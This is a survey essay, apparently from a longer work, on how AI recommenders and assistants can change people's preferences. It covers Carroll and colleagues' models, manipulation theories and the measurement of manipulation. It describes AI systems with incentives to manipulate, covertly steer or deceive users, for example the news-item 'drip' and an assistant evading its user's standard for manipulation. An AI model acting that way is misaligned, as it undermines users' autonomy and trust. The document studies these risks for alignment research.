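the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, if the system takes action a when they are in s and θ. They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

Here a person's reward function is whatever the best available learning technique would infer if applied to her in her current cognitive state. It will therefore reflect hunger and misinformation as well as considered values. It may also depend on how the question is asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that altering the question to make people judge behaviour by the change in expected reward produced better learned reward functions, while altering it to focus on regret did not do so consistently.

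Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to say that someone's reward function has changed when only her factual beliefs have. But separating changes in belief from changes in reward function requires deciding whether to score events by the beliefs she has or by accurate ones. Where nobody can separate them, the model treats learning something, being deceived and acquiring new values in the same way.

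Their main example is Bob, whose feed can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state. His scores are:

| Bob's cognitive state | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by the state Bob is in when the step begins. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 and every later one scores 100, while inaction scores 10 per step. After two steps, constant influence has a total of 0 and inaction has 20. Constant influence has the higher total from the third step on, with 100 against 30 after three steps and 800 against 100 after ten.

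Inaction is always best by Bob's original standard, and influence is always best by the standard he holds after becoming a conspiracy theorist, regardless of which standard he holds at the time. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

A critic could say that if the numbers are right, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is best. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add up scores over time and compare the scores of different selves, which philosophers and economists dispute. They also consider letting the original Bob object more strongly as the horizon grows. Over ten steps, he could prevent the influence by scoring the first conspiracy theory below −800. But the later Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

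Pettigrew's weighting doesn't settle the case either, because someone still has to decide how much weight to give a later self that exists only because the system created him. Over three steps, constant influence scores −300 by Bob's original standard and 300 by his later one. If the later self gets weight w, influence is worth 300w − 300(1 − w). Inaction creates no such self and is worth 30, so influence is better whenever w exceeds 0.55.

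### Influence compared with doing nothing

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, a policy of doing nothing at every step, and call the way her cognitive states change under it the natural reward evolution. A policy influences her if it changes the probability of any sequence of cognitive states from what it would be under the baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy under it influences her.

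This definition is broader than the instrumental control incentive described earlier, because it includes side effects. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The system doesn't use anyone's opinions to earn its reward, but if random actions change people's opinions, the objective still creates an influence incentive. The broader definition is more useful for the person affected, since her opinions change whether the influence is a means to reward or a side effect.

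The baseline is harder to define outside a simple model. A news feed has to show something, and it isn't obvious which ranking counts as doing nothing. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed that ranks items by readers' votes would probably show it. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, showing ordinary news would count as influence.

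### Lock-in and the unhappy poet

Scoring every step by Bob's original standard would protect him, but only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes in them when the system learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing them to him. If he later recovered by chance, the system would draw him back in, whatever he then wanted. Retraining the system on his latest preferences wouldn't necessarily help, because by then he may sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories. A therapy chatbot could do similar harm if it learnt its goal from a patient who still endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking.

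Carroll and colleagues also use an example based on the cooking game Overcooked, in which a person and a robot deliver onions to pots and then deliver the finished soups. At first the person enjoys only delivering soups, but doing either task makes her like it more. Each soup needs three onions, so she would have more to enjoy if she liked delivering onions. If the robot maximises her enjoyment as she plays, it has a reason to block her from the plates until she gives up and delivers onions. If it maximises reward as measured by her initial preferences, it has a reason to stop her from ever delivering an onion, even when she is passing the pot anyway and delivering one would raise the team's score.

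An objective based on a person's initial preferences can also lead the system to change them. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and scores each further step at −10. By his initial preferences, the best policy is still to make him a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as the system runs.

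In Parfit's own case, the desire to write poetry simply lapsed, whereas Derek's aversion comes from fulfilling his desire, much as marriage makes Bykvist's character want to be single. Derek's assistant gains nothing from the aversion itself, but accepts it because it comes with the life he originally wanted. The fixed reading removes the motive to change someone's beliefs to make them easier to satisfy, but it doesn't prevent changes that result from giving someone what they originally wanted.

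Carroll and colleagues judge this outcome undesirable, but allow that readers may disagree. One reason to disagree is that Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and many people value achievements they didn't enjoy. But it is much harder to defend encouraging him for the rest of his life when his later unhappiness can never count against doing so.

### Longer and shorter horizons

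A system's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up reward. A short horizon rules out influence that takes longer to carry out, and it can leave too few steps for other influence to increase total reward, as when Bob's feed has a horizon of only two steps.

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a person with two possible cognitive states, in a world without chance, where a single action can move her permanently from one to the other. Suppose the system scores each step by her state at that step, and can earn a higher average score per step after the move than it could ever earn without it. Then for any sufficiently long horizon, every best policy will make the move. Changing her lowers the total score by a limited amount, while the gain recurs at every step. If the change loses 1,000 points in all and gains 1 per step, the system comes out ahead after 1,000 steps.

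The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob's case, because he recovers when the influence stops, but the arithmetic is similar. The theorem doesn't depend on the change being bad, so it would also apply to a tutor that made a bored pupil love mathematics.

Some influence is optimal only over a short horizon. Suppose a trusting reader scores clickbait at 3 and news at 2. After seeing clickbait, she is permanently disillusioned and scores nothing above 0. A recommender that looks only one step ahead shows her clickbait. Over two steps, clickbait followed by news totals 3, while news followed by news totals 4, so a longer horizon favors preserving her trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

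The longer horizon doesn't fully solve the problem. News followed by clickbait earns 5, because the reader's disillusionment comes after the horizon ends. Extending the horizon to ten steps postpones the clickbait to the tenth, but also gives the system more time to benefit from other kinds of influence. Designers would need to know which kinds were possible before they could choose a safe horizon, and there might not be one.

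### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation it uses | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Satisfaction at the time | Gives a reason to turn her into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | A history she approves of afterwards | Ignores all her earlier objections |
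| Initial reward | The person at the start | What she originally wanted | Can lock her in, or lead to a life she dislikes |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each step without the system | What she would have come to want anyway | Can't count improvements beyond that, and may still cause harmful change |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided she develops as she would have without the system | Satisfaction without influence | Often leaves little except inaction |
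| Myopic reward | The person at the present step | Immediate satisfaction | Allows clickbait and prevents useful planning |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designers choose | Whatever is best by that standard | Requires the right choice, and may still lead her away from that state |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state she could reach | Improvements on inaction that no state scores as worse | Often permits only inaction |

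Privileged reward includes objectives that refer to what someone would want after ideal reflection. ParetoUD stands for Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability, which the next part explains.

In the three main examples, the best policy depends on the objective. The table leaves out privileged reward because that objective's results depend on which state the designers choose.

| Objective | Bob in his original state | Derek before he writes | A trusting reader |
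|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show conspiracy theories | Leave him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
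| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Final reward gives Bob's feed an incentive to influence him even over a single step. If it shows him one conspiracy theory, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores that choice at 100 when he looks back. Derek's assistant can exploit final reward by encouraging him at every step except the last. His old ambition then presumably returns, so he looks back with approval on years he disliked at the time.

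The initial reward and natural shifts reward objectives both lead the system to recommend clickbait, because they score every step by a trusting reader's preferences. She rates clickbait above news, and her later disillusionment doesn't affect the score.

Real-time reward comes closest to what many recommenders do, since they count clicks as users make them. Carroll and colleagues point out that it can go wrong even when a person would favor the same policy in every cognitive state. Suppose a listener scores jazz at 2 and pop at 1 in her usual mood, and at 20 and 10 when she is excited, but only pop excites her. A system that maximizes her total score will play pop first to excite her, even though she prefers jazz in both moods.

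A designer who treats the cognitive state as part of the world and writes a single reward function for the whole still has to choose among the eight objectives. Carroll and colleagues show that such a function can always be written once someone has chosen an objective, provided the state includes the full history. The function has to give Bob's first conspiracy theory some score, and the designer has to decide which version of Bob provides it.

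### Influence that every standard favours

Unambiguous desirability is an attempt to allow helpful influence without first deciding which preferences are legitimate. A policy passes if its expected score is at least as high as that of inaction by the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every reachable θ.

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π when every step is scored by R_θ. Inaction always passes, since it is never worse than itself. ParetoUD therefore also requires that no other passing policy be better by one standard and at least as good by all the others. This excludes inaction whenever some passing policy is better than it by at least one standard.

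For Bob, only inaction passes the test. Under his original standard, inaction totals 30 over three steps, while a single conspiracy theory reduces the total to −80. Under his later standard, inaction totals −300, but this doesn't change the result because the test requires every standard to favour a change.

The test also becomes stricter as systems become more persuasive. A state counts if any policy has a chance of bringing it about, even a policy the system will never follow. If a new assistant could turn Ana into a fanatic who hated concerts, the fanatic's possible objection would be enough to rule out concert tickets for the real Ana. Leaving out extreme states would avoid this absurd result, but designers would then have to decide which preferences are legitimate, and the test was meant to spare them that decision.

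Influence that passes the test can still be harmful. In another example, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one. The assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. His daily score then rises from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but it is −5 by the standard he ends up with, mostly because of the anxiety. The policy still passes because drinking more also scores higher by the standards he holds when he is more anxious. Those standards apply the same penalty for anxiety to both the assistant's policy and inaction, so the penalty doesn't affect the comparison.

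Carroll and colleagues say this result is hard to assess. It suggests that the standards can all agree without accounting for the harm of moving from one to another. The researchers acknowledge a related limitation of their model, which has no direct way to express a preference about how one's own preferences change.

### One structure with two meanings

Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once exercise has given her energy, she scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she is tired. If the trainer stops nudging her, she becomes tired again.

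Diana's case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's, but many people would think the trainer should nudge her and the feed should leave Bob alone. If they are right, no rule that uses only the formal structure can give the right answer in both cases. A rule that privileges the person's original state protects Bob but also stops the trainer from nudging Diana, and ParetoUD does the same.

One could object that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different. Perhaps Diana enjoys having exercised, or Bob would be ashamed if he learnt how the feed had changed him. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that anyone could learn every relevant fact and express it as a reward. Designers can easily write separate objectives for Bob and Diana, but a general assistant will meet thousands of cases they didn't foresee, and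 will need some way to tell whether each is more like Bob's or Diana's. Even Diana's case is unclear, because she may have a right to rest without interference.

### Extensions from 2026

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that a person's cognitive state changes, but argue that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable and so must be governed. They object that unambiguous desirability makes alignment trivial by favouring inaction. The objection is often fair, but they overstate it when they say that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction always passes the desirability test, but the efficiency condition can exclude it, as it does in the case of the man who drinks too little water.

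Their own model separates a person's beliefs about the world from her preferences, which they divide into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. It also separates what the system does from how designers present its options. The system tries to improve her well-being within limits on how it may change her. It should avoid creating lasting conflict between her wants and her values, and it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. Other limits concern how far her preferences may move from a baseline, whether she ends up approving of the result, and whether her factual errors increase.

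The last of these limits can distinguish Bob from Diana because Kanwal and Tran include information about accuracy that the two reward tables lack. Bob would approve of his feed at the end, so asking for his approval doesn't protect him, but conspiracy theories add to his factual errors. Diana's nudges need not mislead her about anything. This last limit wouldn't protect someone whose assistant persuaded her, without making false claims, that diligence matters less than leisure. If she approved at the end, only the limit on the size of the change might prevent that change. Kanwal and Tran leave open what that limit should be, how to measure change and which baseline to use. For a tutoring system, they suggest that the baseline might be a human tutor rather than no tutor.

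Tomašev and colleagues study lock-in across a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant has a model of its user's values, and at every step the model moves a fraction λ of the way towards her current values. Her values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's model and a fraction w of the way towards a target, the values best suited to current conditions. Neighbours and chance also affect her values. The target can drift slowly or jump, for example after a technological breakthrough.

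If we leave out neighbours and chance and let the target move at a steady speed v, these rules imply that her values eventually trail it by

(v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.05, she lags eleven times as far behind as she would without an assistant. If the assistant updates its model ten times as fast, she lags only twice as far behind as she would without one. Tomašev and colleagues conclude from their analysis and simulations that strong alignment to a slowly changing model of people's values can prevent timely adaptation, and that a more adaptive approach may reduce this risk. They also describe a trust trap, in which a user keeps relying on an assistant because it agrees with her, even though both have fallen behind.

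These results come from a simplified mathematical model, not from measurements of people. The model assumes that some values suit current conditions best, so lagging behind is a loss by definition. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making an ethical claim, and note that resisting a social change may be morally necessary. In such a case, an assistant that slows a user's adaptation might be helping her keep the better values.

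## Telling manipulation from teaching and honest persuasion

An adviser who never changed anyone's mind about what is worth doing would be of little use. Ada might ask her assistant what other towns have done with empty plots, and come away caring more about people who have no car. If the assistant's objective penalised every change in her beliefs, it would do best to tell her only things that wouldn't change her opinions. Some researchers have nonetheless proposed treating all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) object in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises is meant to change what the pupil believes, and would be useless otherwise. People can also ask to be influenced, for example by a feed that gets them to learn more mathematics.

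The assistant can't avoid influencing Ada, because it has to mention some fact first, but that doesn't entitle it to pick whatever will make her want a car park. A surgeon can't be neutral either. She can tell a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation or that 10 per cent die, and some evidence suggests that patients more often choose the operation when they hear about survival. Some defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, conclude that choosing the wording deliberately isn't manipulative, since some wording is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a good reason to doubt this. A man going to a job interview in a packed subway car is bound to bump into people, but he isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

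### Four ways to change a mayor's mind

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Four cases help to compare their definitions. In each, Ada ends up with different views about what the town should build.

- **The teacher.** Ada takes an evening course in architecture. The teacher is full of enthusiasm, shows her what to look for, and sets essays in which she has to argue against him. By the end she thinks beauty matters more in a public building than she used to.
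- **The therapist.** Ada dreads complaints, so she favours whatever nobody will complain about. She asks a therapist for help. The therapist explains her method, then has Ada make small unpopular decisions until the dread fades. Ada's ranking of projects changes as a result.
- **The salesman.** He sells car parks and says only true things. He tells Ada about three museums that went bankrupt last year, but not about the sixty that did well.
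- **The drip.** Every morning for a year, the assistant sends Ada one accurate news item, usually about parking. It picks the item that it predicts will do most to make her favour a car park. No single item is misleading.

Most people would probably accept what the teacher and the therapist do and object to the salesman and the drip. Carroll and colleagues mention a familiar example of the salesman's method, in which someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane tells him about recent crashes that really happened.

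### Bypassing reason

People often say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken strictly, this means that the target's deliberation plays no part in producing the behaviour, as would be true of subliminal advertising if it worked the way people imagine. The teacher, the salesman and the assistant all give Ada something to think about, so none of them manipulates her in this sense, even though the salesman and the assistant are the doubtful cases. The therapist, a good case, comes closest to manipulating her because the exercises resemble conditioning.

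A looser definition of manipulation includes any non-rational influence. It would cover a teacher's enthusiasm, graphic warnings about smoking, and dressing up for an interview. We could avoid this by counting appropriate emotions as part of reason, but we would then need to know which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is close to the original question.

In the philosopher Massimo Renzo's subtler version, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. This fits the salesman, who uses Ada's ability to learn from examples to give her a bad estimate of the risk. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that accounts of this kind need to specify which notion of a reason they mean, such as moral, prudential or subjective. This matters especially for evaluative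 beliefs, because people may disagree about whether Ada has more reason to favour a museum or a car park.

### Falling short of an ideal

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. On this account, the therapist does the opposite of manipulating Ada, because Ada's dread was out of proportion. The salesman manipulates her, because his true statements lead her to a false belief about how risky museums are.

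The assistant manipulates Ada if its year of news items makes her pay more attention to parking than parking deserves. But if parking really is the town's most neglected problem, the items bring her attention closer to the ideal, and on Noggle's account the assistant has done nothing manipulative. Yet it would have sent the same items even if parking had hardly mattered, as long as they had the same effect on her.

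Philosophers also disagree about whose view of the ideals counts. If it is the influencer's, a salesman who sincerely believes that museums are doomed isn't manipulating Ada, and it is unclear how the test would apply to a machine that may have no view about which emotions are appropriate. If the ideals are objective, a sincere teacher with a mistaken theory of architecture may be manipulating his class. Anne Barnhill adds the condition that the target falls short of the ideals in ways that are typically or probably not in the target's self-interest.

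To tell whether an evaluative belief is false, designers would need to know what is good, and they rely on Ada's beliefs because they don't know this themselves. Noggle's account is therefore most useful for detecting factual errors and misplaced attention.

Noggle's account also has trouble with pressure. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone needn't give them any false belief or unsuitable emotion. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover mistakes in general, including akratic choices, which people make against their better judgement. Parents make such a mistake if they buy the phone while thinking they shouldn't. Whether pressure always works this way is still disputed.

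### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision, so the manipulation fails if she notices it. *Online Manipulation* (2019) gives the example of advertisers who could target teenagers on Facebook at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure".

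The teacher and the therapist work openly. It is less clear whether the salesman does. Ada knows that he wants to sell her a car park, and she can easily look up how other museums have done, but until she does she won't know what he left out. The assistant's drip of items is covert, because she would need to see many of them, along with those it rejected, to work out how it was choosing. If the assistant had explained its method on the first day, its influence would not have been hidden, but it might have worked almost as well.

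In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one example, from Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing that this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. In another, from Gorin, Adams is competing for a promotion with Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and doesn't hide why. She relapses and loses the promotion. Hidden influence also isn't always manipulative. A patient under anaesthetic is unaware of what the nurse is doing, but the nurse isn't manipulating him.

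Klenk explains why the idea that manipulation is hidden influence is nonetheless attractive. If someone is aware of an influence and goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it. If they go along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Manipulation seems to fit between the two if the influence is hidden. Carroll and colleagues accept this reasoning, and hold that a person who is aware of an influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't.

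Janice's case doesn't fit persuasion or coercion well. Her father gives her no new evidence that the city is dangerous, so he hasn't persuaded her in the ordinary sense. He hasn't coerced her either, because she could still have gone, and the definition of coercion that Carroll and colleagues take from Allen Wood requires leaving someone only one acceptable option.

### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's alternative account, someone manipulates another person if he chooses his method of influencing her without regard to whether it reveals reasons for her to do, think or feel as he wishes. Klenk first called this carelessness, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he now calls it indifference because "carelessness" suggests laziness, and many manipulators plan carefully. His example is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to, without caring whether it is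 true.

The teacher picks buildings that show Ada why beauty matters, and the therapist picks exercises that show her that complaints do little harm. The salesman chooses facts for how well they sell car parks. The assistant chooses items for their predicted effect, so it is manipulating her even if parking deserves her attention. Klenk's account therefore explains what was wrong with the drip in the case where Noggle's account doesn't count it as manipulation.

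| Account | Teacher | Therapist | Salesman | Drip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strictly | No | Perhaps | No | No |
| Falling short of ideals | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless parking deserves the attention |
| Hidden influence | No | No | Doubtful | Yes, while she can't tell how the assistant chooses |
| Indifference to reasons | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The account also applies to machines, because it depends on what explains the choice of a message and doesn't require malice. The blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* similarly focuses on non-accidental influence. A system that learns only from whether Ada changes her mind will learn to give her reasons only if that happens to be what works.

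But indifference to reasons seems too broad a test for manipulation. A candidate who buys a suit for an interview usually thinks about its effect and not about what it reveals, and few people would call that manipulation. The test also misses some harmful influence. A sincere conspiracy theorist who patiently explains everything he takes to be evidence isn't indifferent to reasons, yet an assistant that resembled him could do Ada a lot of harm.

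Some philosophers have given up on an exact definition. Shlomo Cohen (2025) classifies influence as manipulation by how closely it resembles clear cases, with no sharp boundary. Relevant features include exploiting someone's weaknesses, concealment and unwanted effects. Barnhill suggests that it is often enough to identify the feature people are complaining about and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition would be enough for a legal right against manipulation. A vague boundary is riskier in an objective that a system maximises, because the system may find the most effective influence that just escapes the penalty for manipulation.

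### Judging a preference by its history

These accounts look at what the influencer does. Another approach looks at how the person came to have her preference, whether or not anyone intended it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, meaning that an unconscious process has made him think less of what he can't have. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want what she can get, and with learning from experience.

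One sign that a preference is adaptive is that it reverses when the person's circumstances do. Someone who prefers the city while living there, and the country as soon as she moves back, has adapted to each place rather than learnt from living in both, since a learnt preference should survive the move. Suppose Ada hears that the museum's grant has fallen through, and soon decides that museums are stuffy anyway. If her enthusiasm returns with the grant, her dislike was adaptive. An assistant that controls which options she has could therefore change what she values without giving her any arguments. The drip isn't an adaptation to lost options, but it also changes her preferences without her awareness, which is the feature of adaptation that troubled Elster.

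Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), objects that many adjustments of this kind are healthy, as when children stop wanting to fly like birds. She is also concerned about people like those Sen describes, who have given nothing up because they never wanted more. She judges preferences partly by their content, using a list of things that every person should be able to do and be. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that people often have good reason to act on such preferences, provided they would endorse them on reflection. This is plausible for the fox, who gains nothing by longing for the grapes, but less reassuring for Ada if the assistant has also influenced how she reflects.

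Nora Ammann applies the question to AI in the essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023). She argues that people's values are malleable, that only some changes to them are legitimate, and that AI systems could do harm both by causing illegitimate changes and by preventing legitimate ones. Roughly, a change is legitimate if the process behind it leaves the person able to determine her own values. Ada can argue with the teacher and stop seeing the therapist, but she can't contest a method of selection she doesn't know about. This criterion is hard to apply to very persuasive systems, because someone may keep every opportunity to object and never want to.

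### Measuring manipulation by machines

Carroll and colleagues identify four dimensions that definitions of manipulation draw on (incentive, intent, covertness and harm). They ask how researchers could measure each in an AI system, but they don't choose a single definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward or lowers its loss in training. Causal influence diagrams can show this, but researchers have to consider the whole training setup, since a language model that learns to imitate text may pick up manipulative behaviour from novels even if its designers never reward it for influencing anyone. The diagrams may also mislead because they need separate nodes for a person's beliefs and preferences, while the system may represent people quite differently. Its planning might then not look like planning to influence anyone.

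A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never learn to act on it, and an untrained system could produce a manipulative message by chance, without any such incentive. Still, Carroll and colleagues expect much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives, which designers can change.

*Intent* distinguishes systematic behaviour from flukes. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They do not claim that the system has a mind. Roughly, on a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intended an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no better alternative according to its own model of the world and utility function. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody can directly read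 its model of the world.

Another test, based on work by Kenton and colleagues, uses only the system's behaviour. Researchers change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts. They could train Ada's assistant with simulated mayors who ignore news items but respond to photographs. If it switches to photographs of traffic jams and so keeps its influence, the influence looks planned.

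*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Researchers could ask her whether she noticed, but she may be mistaken, and the question may prompt her to say yes. A better measure may be how well she understands the system. For example, they could show Ada two news items and ask which one the assistant will send tomorrow. If she does no better than chance, she probably doesn't know how it chooses, though the system's designers might not do much better.

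*Harm* requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so designers again face the problem of choosing a baseline. They must also decide which parts of a person the system should have no incentive to change. Farquhar and colleagues call these parts the delicate state. It might include Ada's ranking of projects but not her knowledge of building costs, though learning about costs can change the ranking.

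Manipulation doesn't always harm its target. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to opt out, and some would call this beneficial manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be right to do so, all things considered, though it would have been better to find another way.

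Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how they want to be influenced. A social network could ask its users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The first answer is safer to rely on, because people like Bob approve of the change once it has happened.

### Whether the concept depends on free will

In debates about free will, "manipulation" usually means something more drastic than it does in everyday use, such as reprogramming most of a person's mental states. Some philosophers argue that nobody in a deterministic universe would be free, because living in one would be much like being reprogrammed in this way. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises a related doubt about the everyday concept of manipulation.

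He starts with how people ordinarily think about choice. When we watch someone reach for her coffee, we can't predict her exact movements, but we can predict that she will drink it. We explain this by saying that she wants coffee, and we treat the wanting as if it had no cause. If we learn of a cause, such as a hormone from an empty stomach, the choice seems a little less her own. She seems less free the better the explanation predicts what she does.

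Byrnes thinks our idea of manipulation depends on this picture. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it. We trace the action back to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's, so we say that Bob manipulated him. We also use the word to express disapproval, and call influence we like "counsel" instead. This is why a book on the subject is titled *How to Win Friends and Influence People* and doesn't use the word "manipulate".

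Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable AI to form accurate concepts and to see people as systems that respond predictably to their surroundings, much as an engineer sees a pile of rocks. Such an AI would find no point at which its influence begins to override a person's will, because everything that person wants already has outside causes. If its designers had trained it both to avoid manipulation and to care about some outcome, it might gradually shift people's norms towards that outcome while thinking of this as helpful advice. People who learn to influence others often do the same.

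Byrnes allows that false intuitions can be harmless. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but he could still plan lunar flights for NASA, because he would use physics rather than his intuition. He thinks the comparison is discouraging for AI, since a system that models people accurately would also stop relying on the intuition behind the concept of manipulation, and would drop the concept too.

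Byrnes looks for a substitute concept and doesn't find one. Abram Demski's notion of Vingean agency defines an agent as something whose goals we can predict better than its actions. But someone whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting paperclips, and who then made ingenious plans to get them, would still be an agent in this sense. Byrnes also considers a system with no aims about what people end up wanting, but he thinks a system can't explain anything difficult without aims about what they come to believe. He guesses that no definition precise enough for alignment exists. His guess concerns future systems with motivations modelled on the human brain, and he declines to apply it to language models.

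### Replies to Byrnes

Several comments on the post define manipulation without mentioning free will. In one, a person, H, and an AI, A, each have preferences. A tells H falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give H false beliefs, and H acts on them in a way that serves A's preferences. This is a workable definition of deception and covers the salesman. Byrnes replied that free will needn't come up in any particular example, and that he had mainly wanted readers to be open to the possibility that manipulation has no exact definition. The comment shows that part of the concept can be defined exactly. But the definition treats H's preferences as given, so it doesn't cover the drip, which could change what Ada values while making her factual beliefs more accurate.

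Max Harms proposed penalising an AI for changing people's values at all, until someone finds a better rule. Byrnes objected that even true information changes what people want. Harms replied by distinguishing a person's values from her plans. An AI that follows his rule may tell him that a shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. He is worried about an AI that warps his values with a series of facts, which is the danger of the drip. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but said he had no good idea how to build the distinction into the kind of AI he studies. The rule would also stop the assistant from offering Ada good arguments about what matters.

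Another commenter thinks people can draw the line case by case, by telling an AI not to influence them in any way they would consider manipulative and to report doubtful cases. An AI that likes pink ponies, for example, would have to admit that it planned to keep describing possible futures in ways that emphasise how wonderful ponies are, and its user could then allow or forbid this.

A critic replied that an AI that wanted ponies would look for ways to influence its user that she wouldn't recognise as manipulation at the time, even if she would call them severe manipulation now. It might also steer her away from asking. The first commenter answered that an AI that really wanted to follow the instruction would use all its intelligence to apply her standard, not to evade it. That seems right, but it assumes that designers can already give a system this aim and make it outweigh the system's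 other aims.

Consent raises similar difficulties. One comment points out that people can consent to influence that would otherwise be manipulative, as they do in therapy. Another replies that some people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel their therapist or coach manipulated them, and that agreeing to treatment doesn't mean accepting whatever happens in it. Ada's consent helps justify what her therapist does because she knows the method and can stop.

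A further reply uses a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, that people should trust their own future opinions. In symbols,

Pr_now(A | Pr_later(A) = r) = r.

If Ada learnt only that she would be 90 per cent sure of something after her architecture course, she should be 90 per cent sure of it now. This principle has exceptions. People don't trust the opinions they will have when drunk, and many refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more. The commenter calls a change of opinion legitimate if it respects the principle. Ada would expect the course or the therapy to improve her judgement, but she wouldn't expect that of the salesman or the assistant if she knew how they chose their facts.

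This test matches the usual judgment in all four cases and doesn't require uncaused choices. An AI could apply it no matter how well it predicted Ada, because the test concerns which of her future opinions she would trust. But she may trust the wrong sources. For example, she may trust an assistant too much about museums because it has been reliable about bus timetables for a year. The commenter accepts that we don't yet know what makes a change legitimate, and expects the answer to be as complex as human values.

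## What happens when systems are trained on people's approval

In the main experiments on influence, researchers trained recommenders on clicks and chatbots on ratings, or told a chatbot to persuade people. None of these experiments gave a system the explicit objective of bringing about what its principal believes is good, so the results bear on separate steps of the five-premise argument for manipulation, not on the whole argument.

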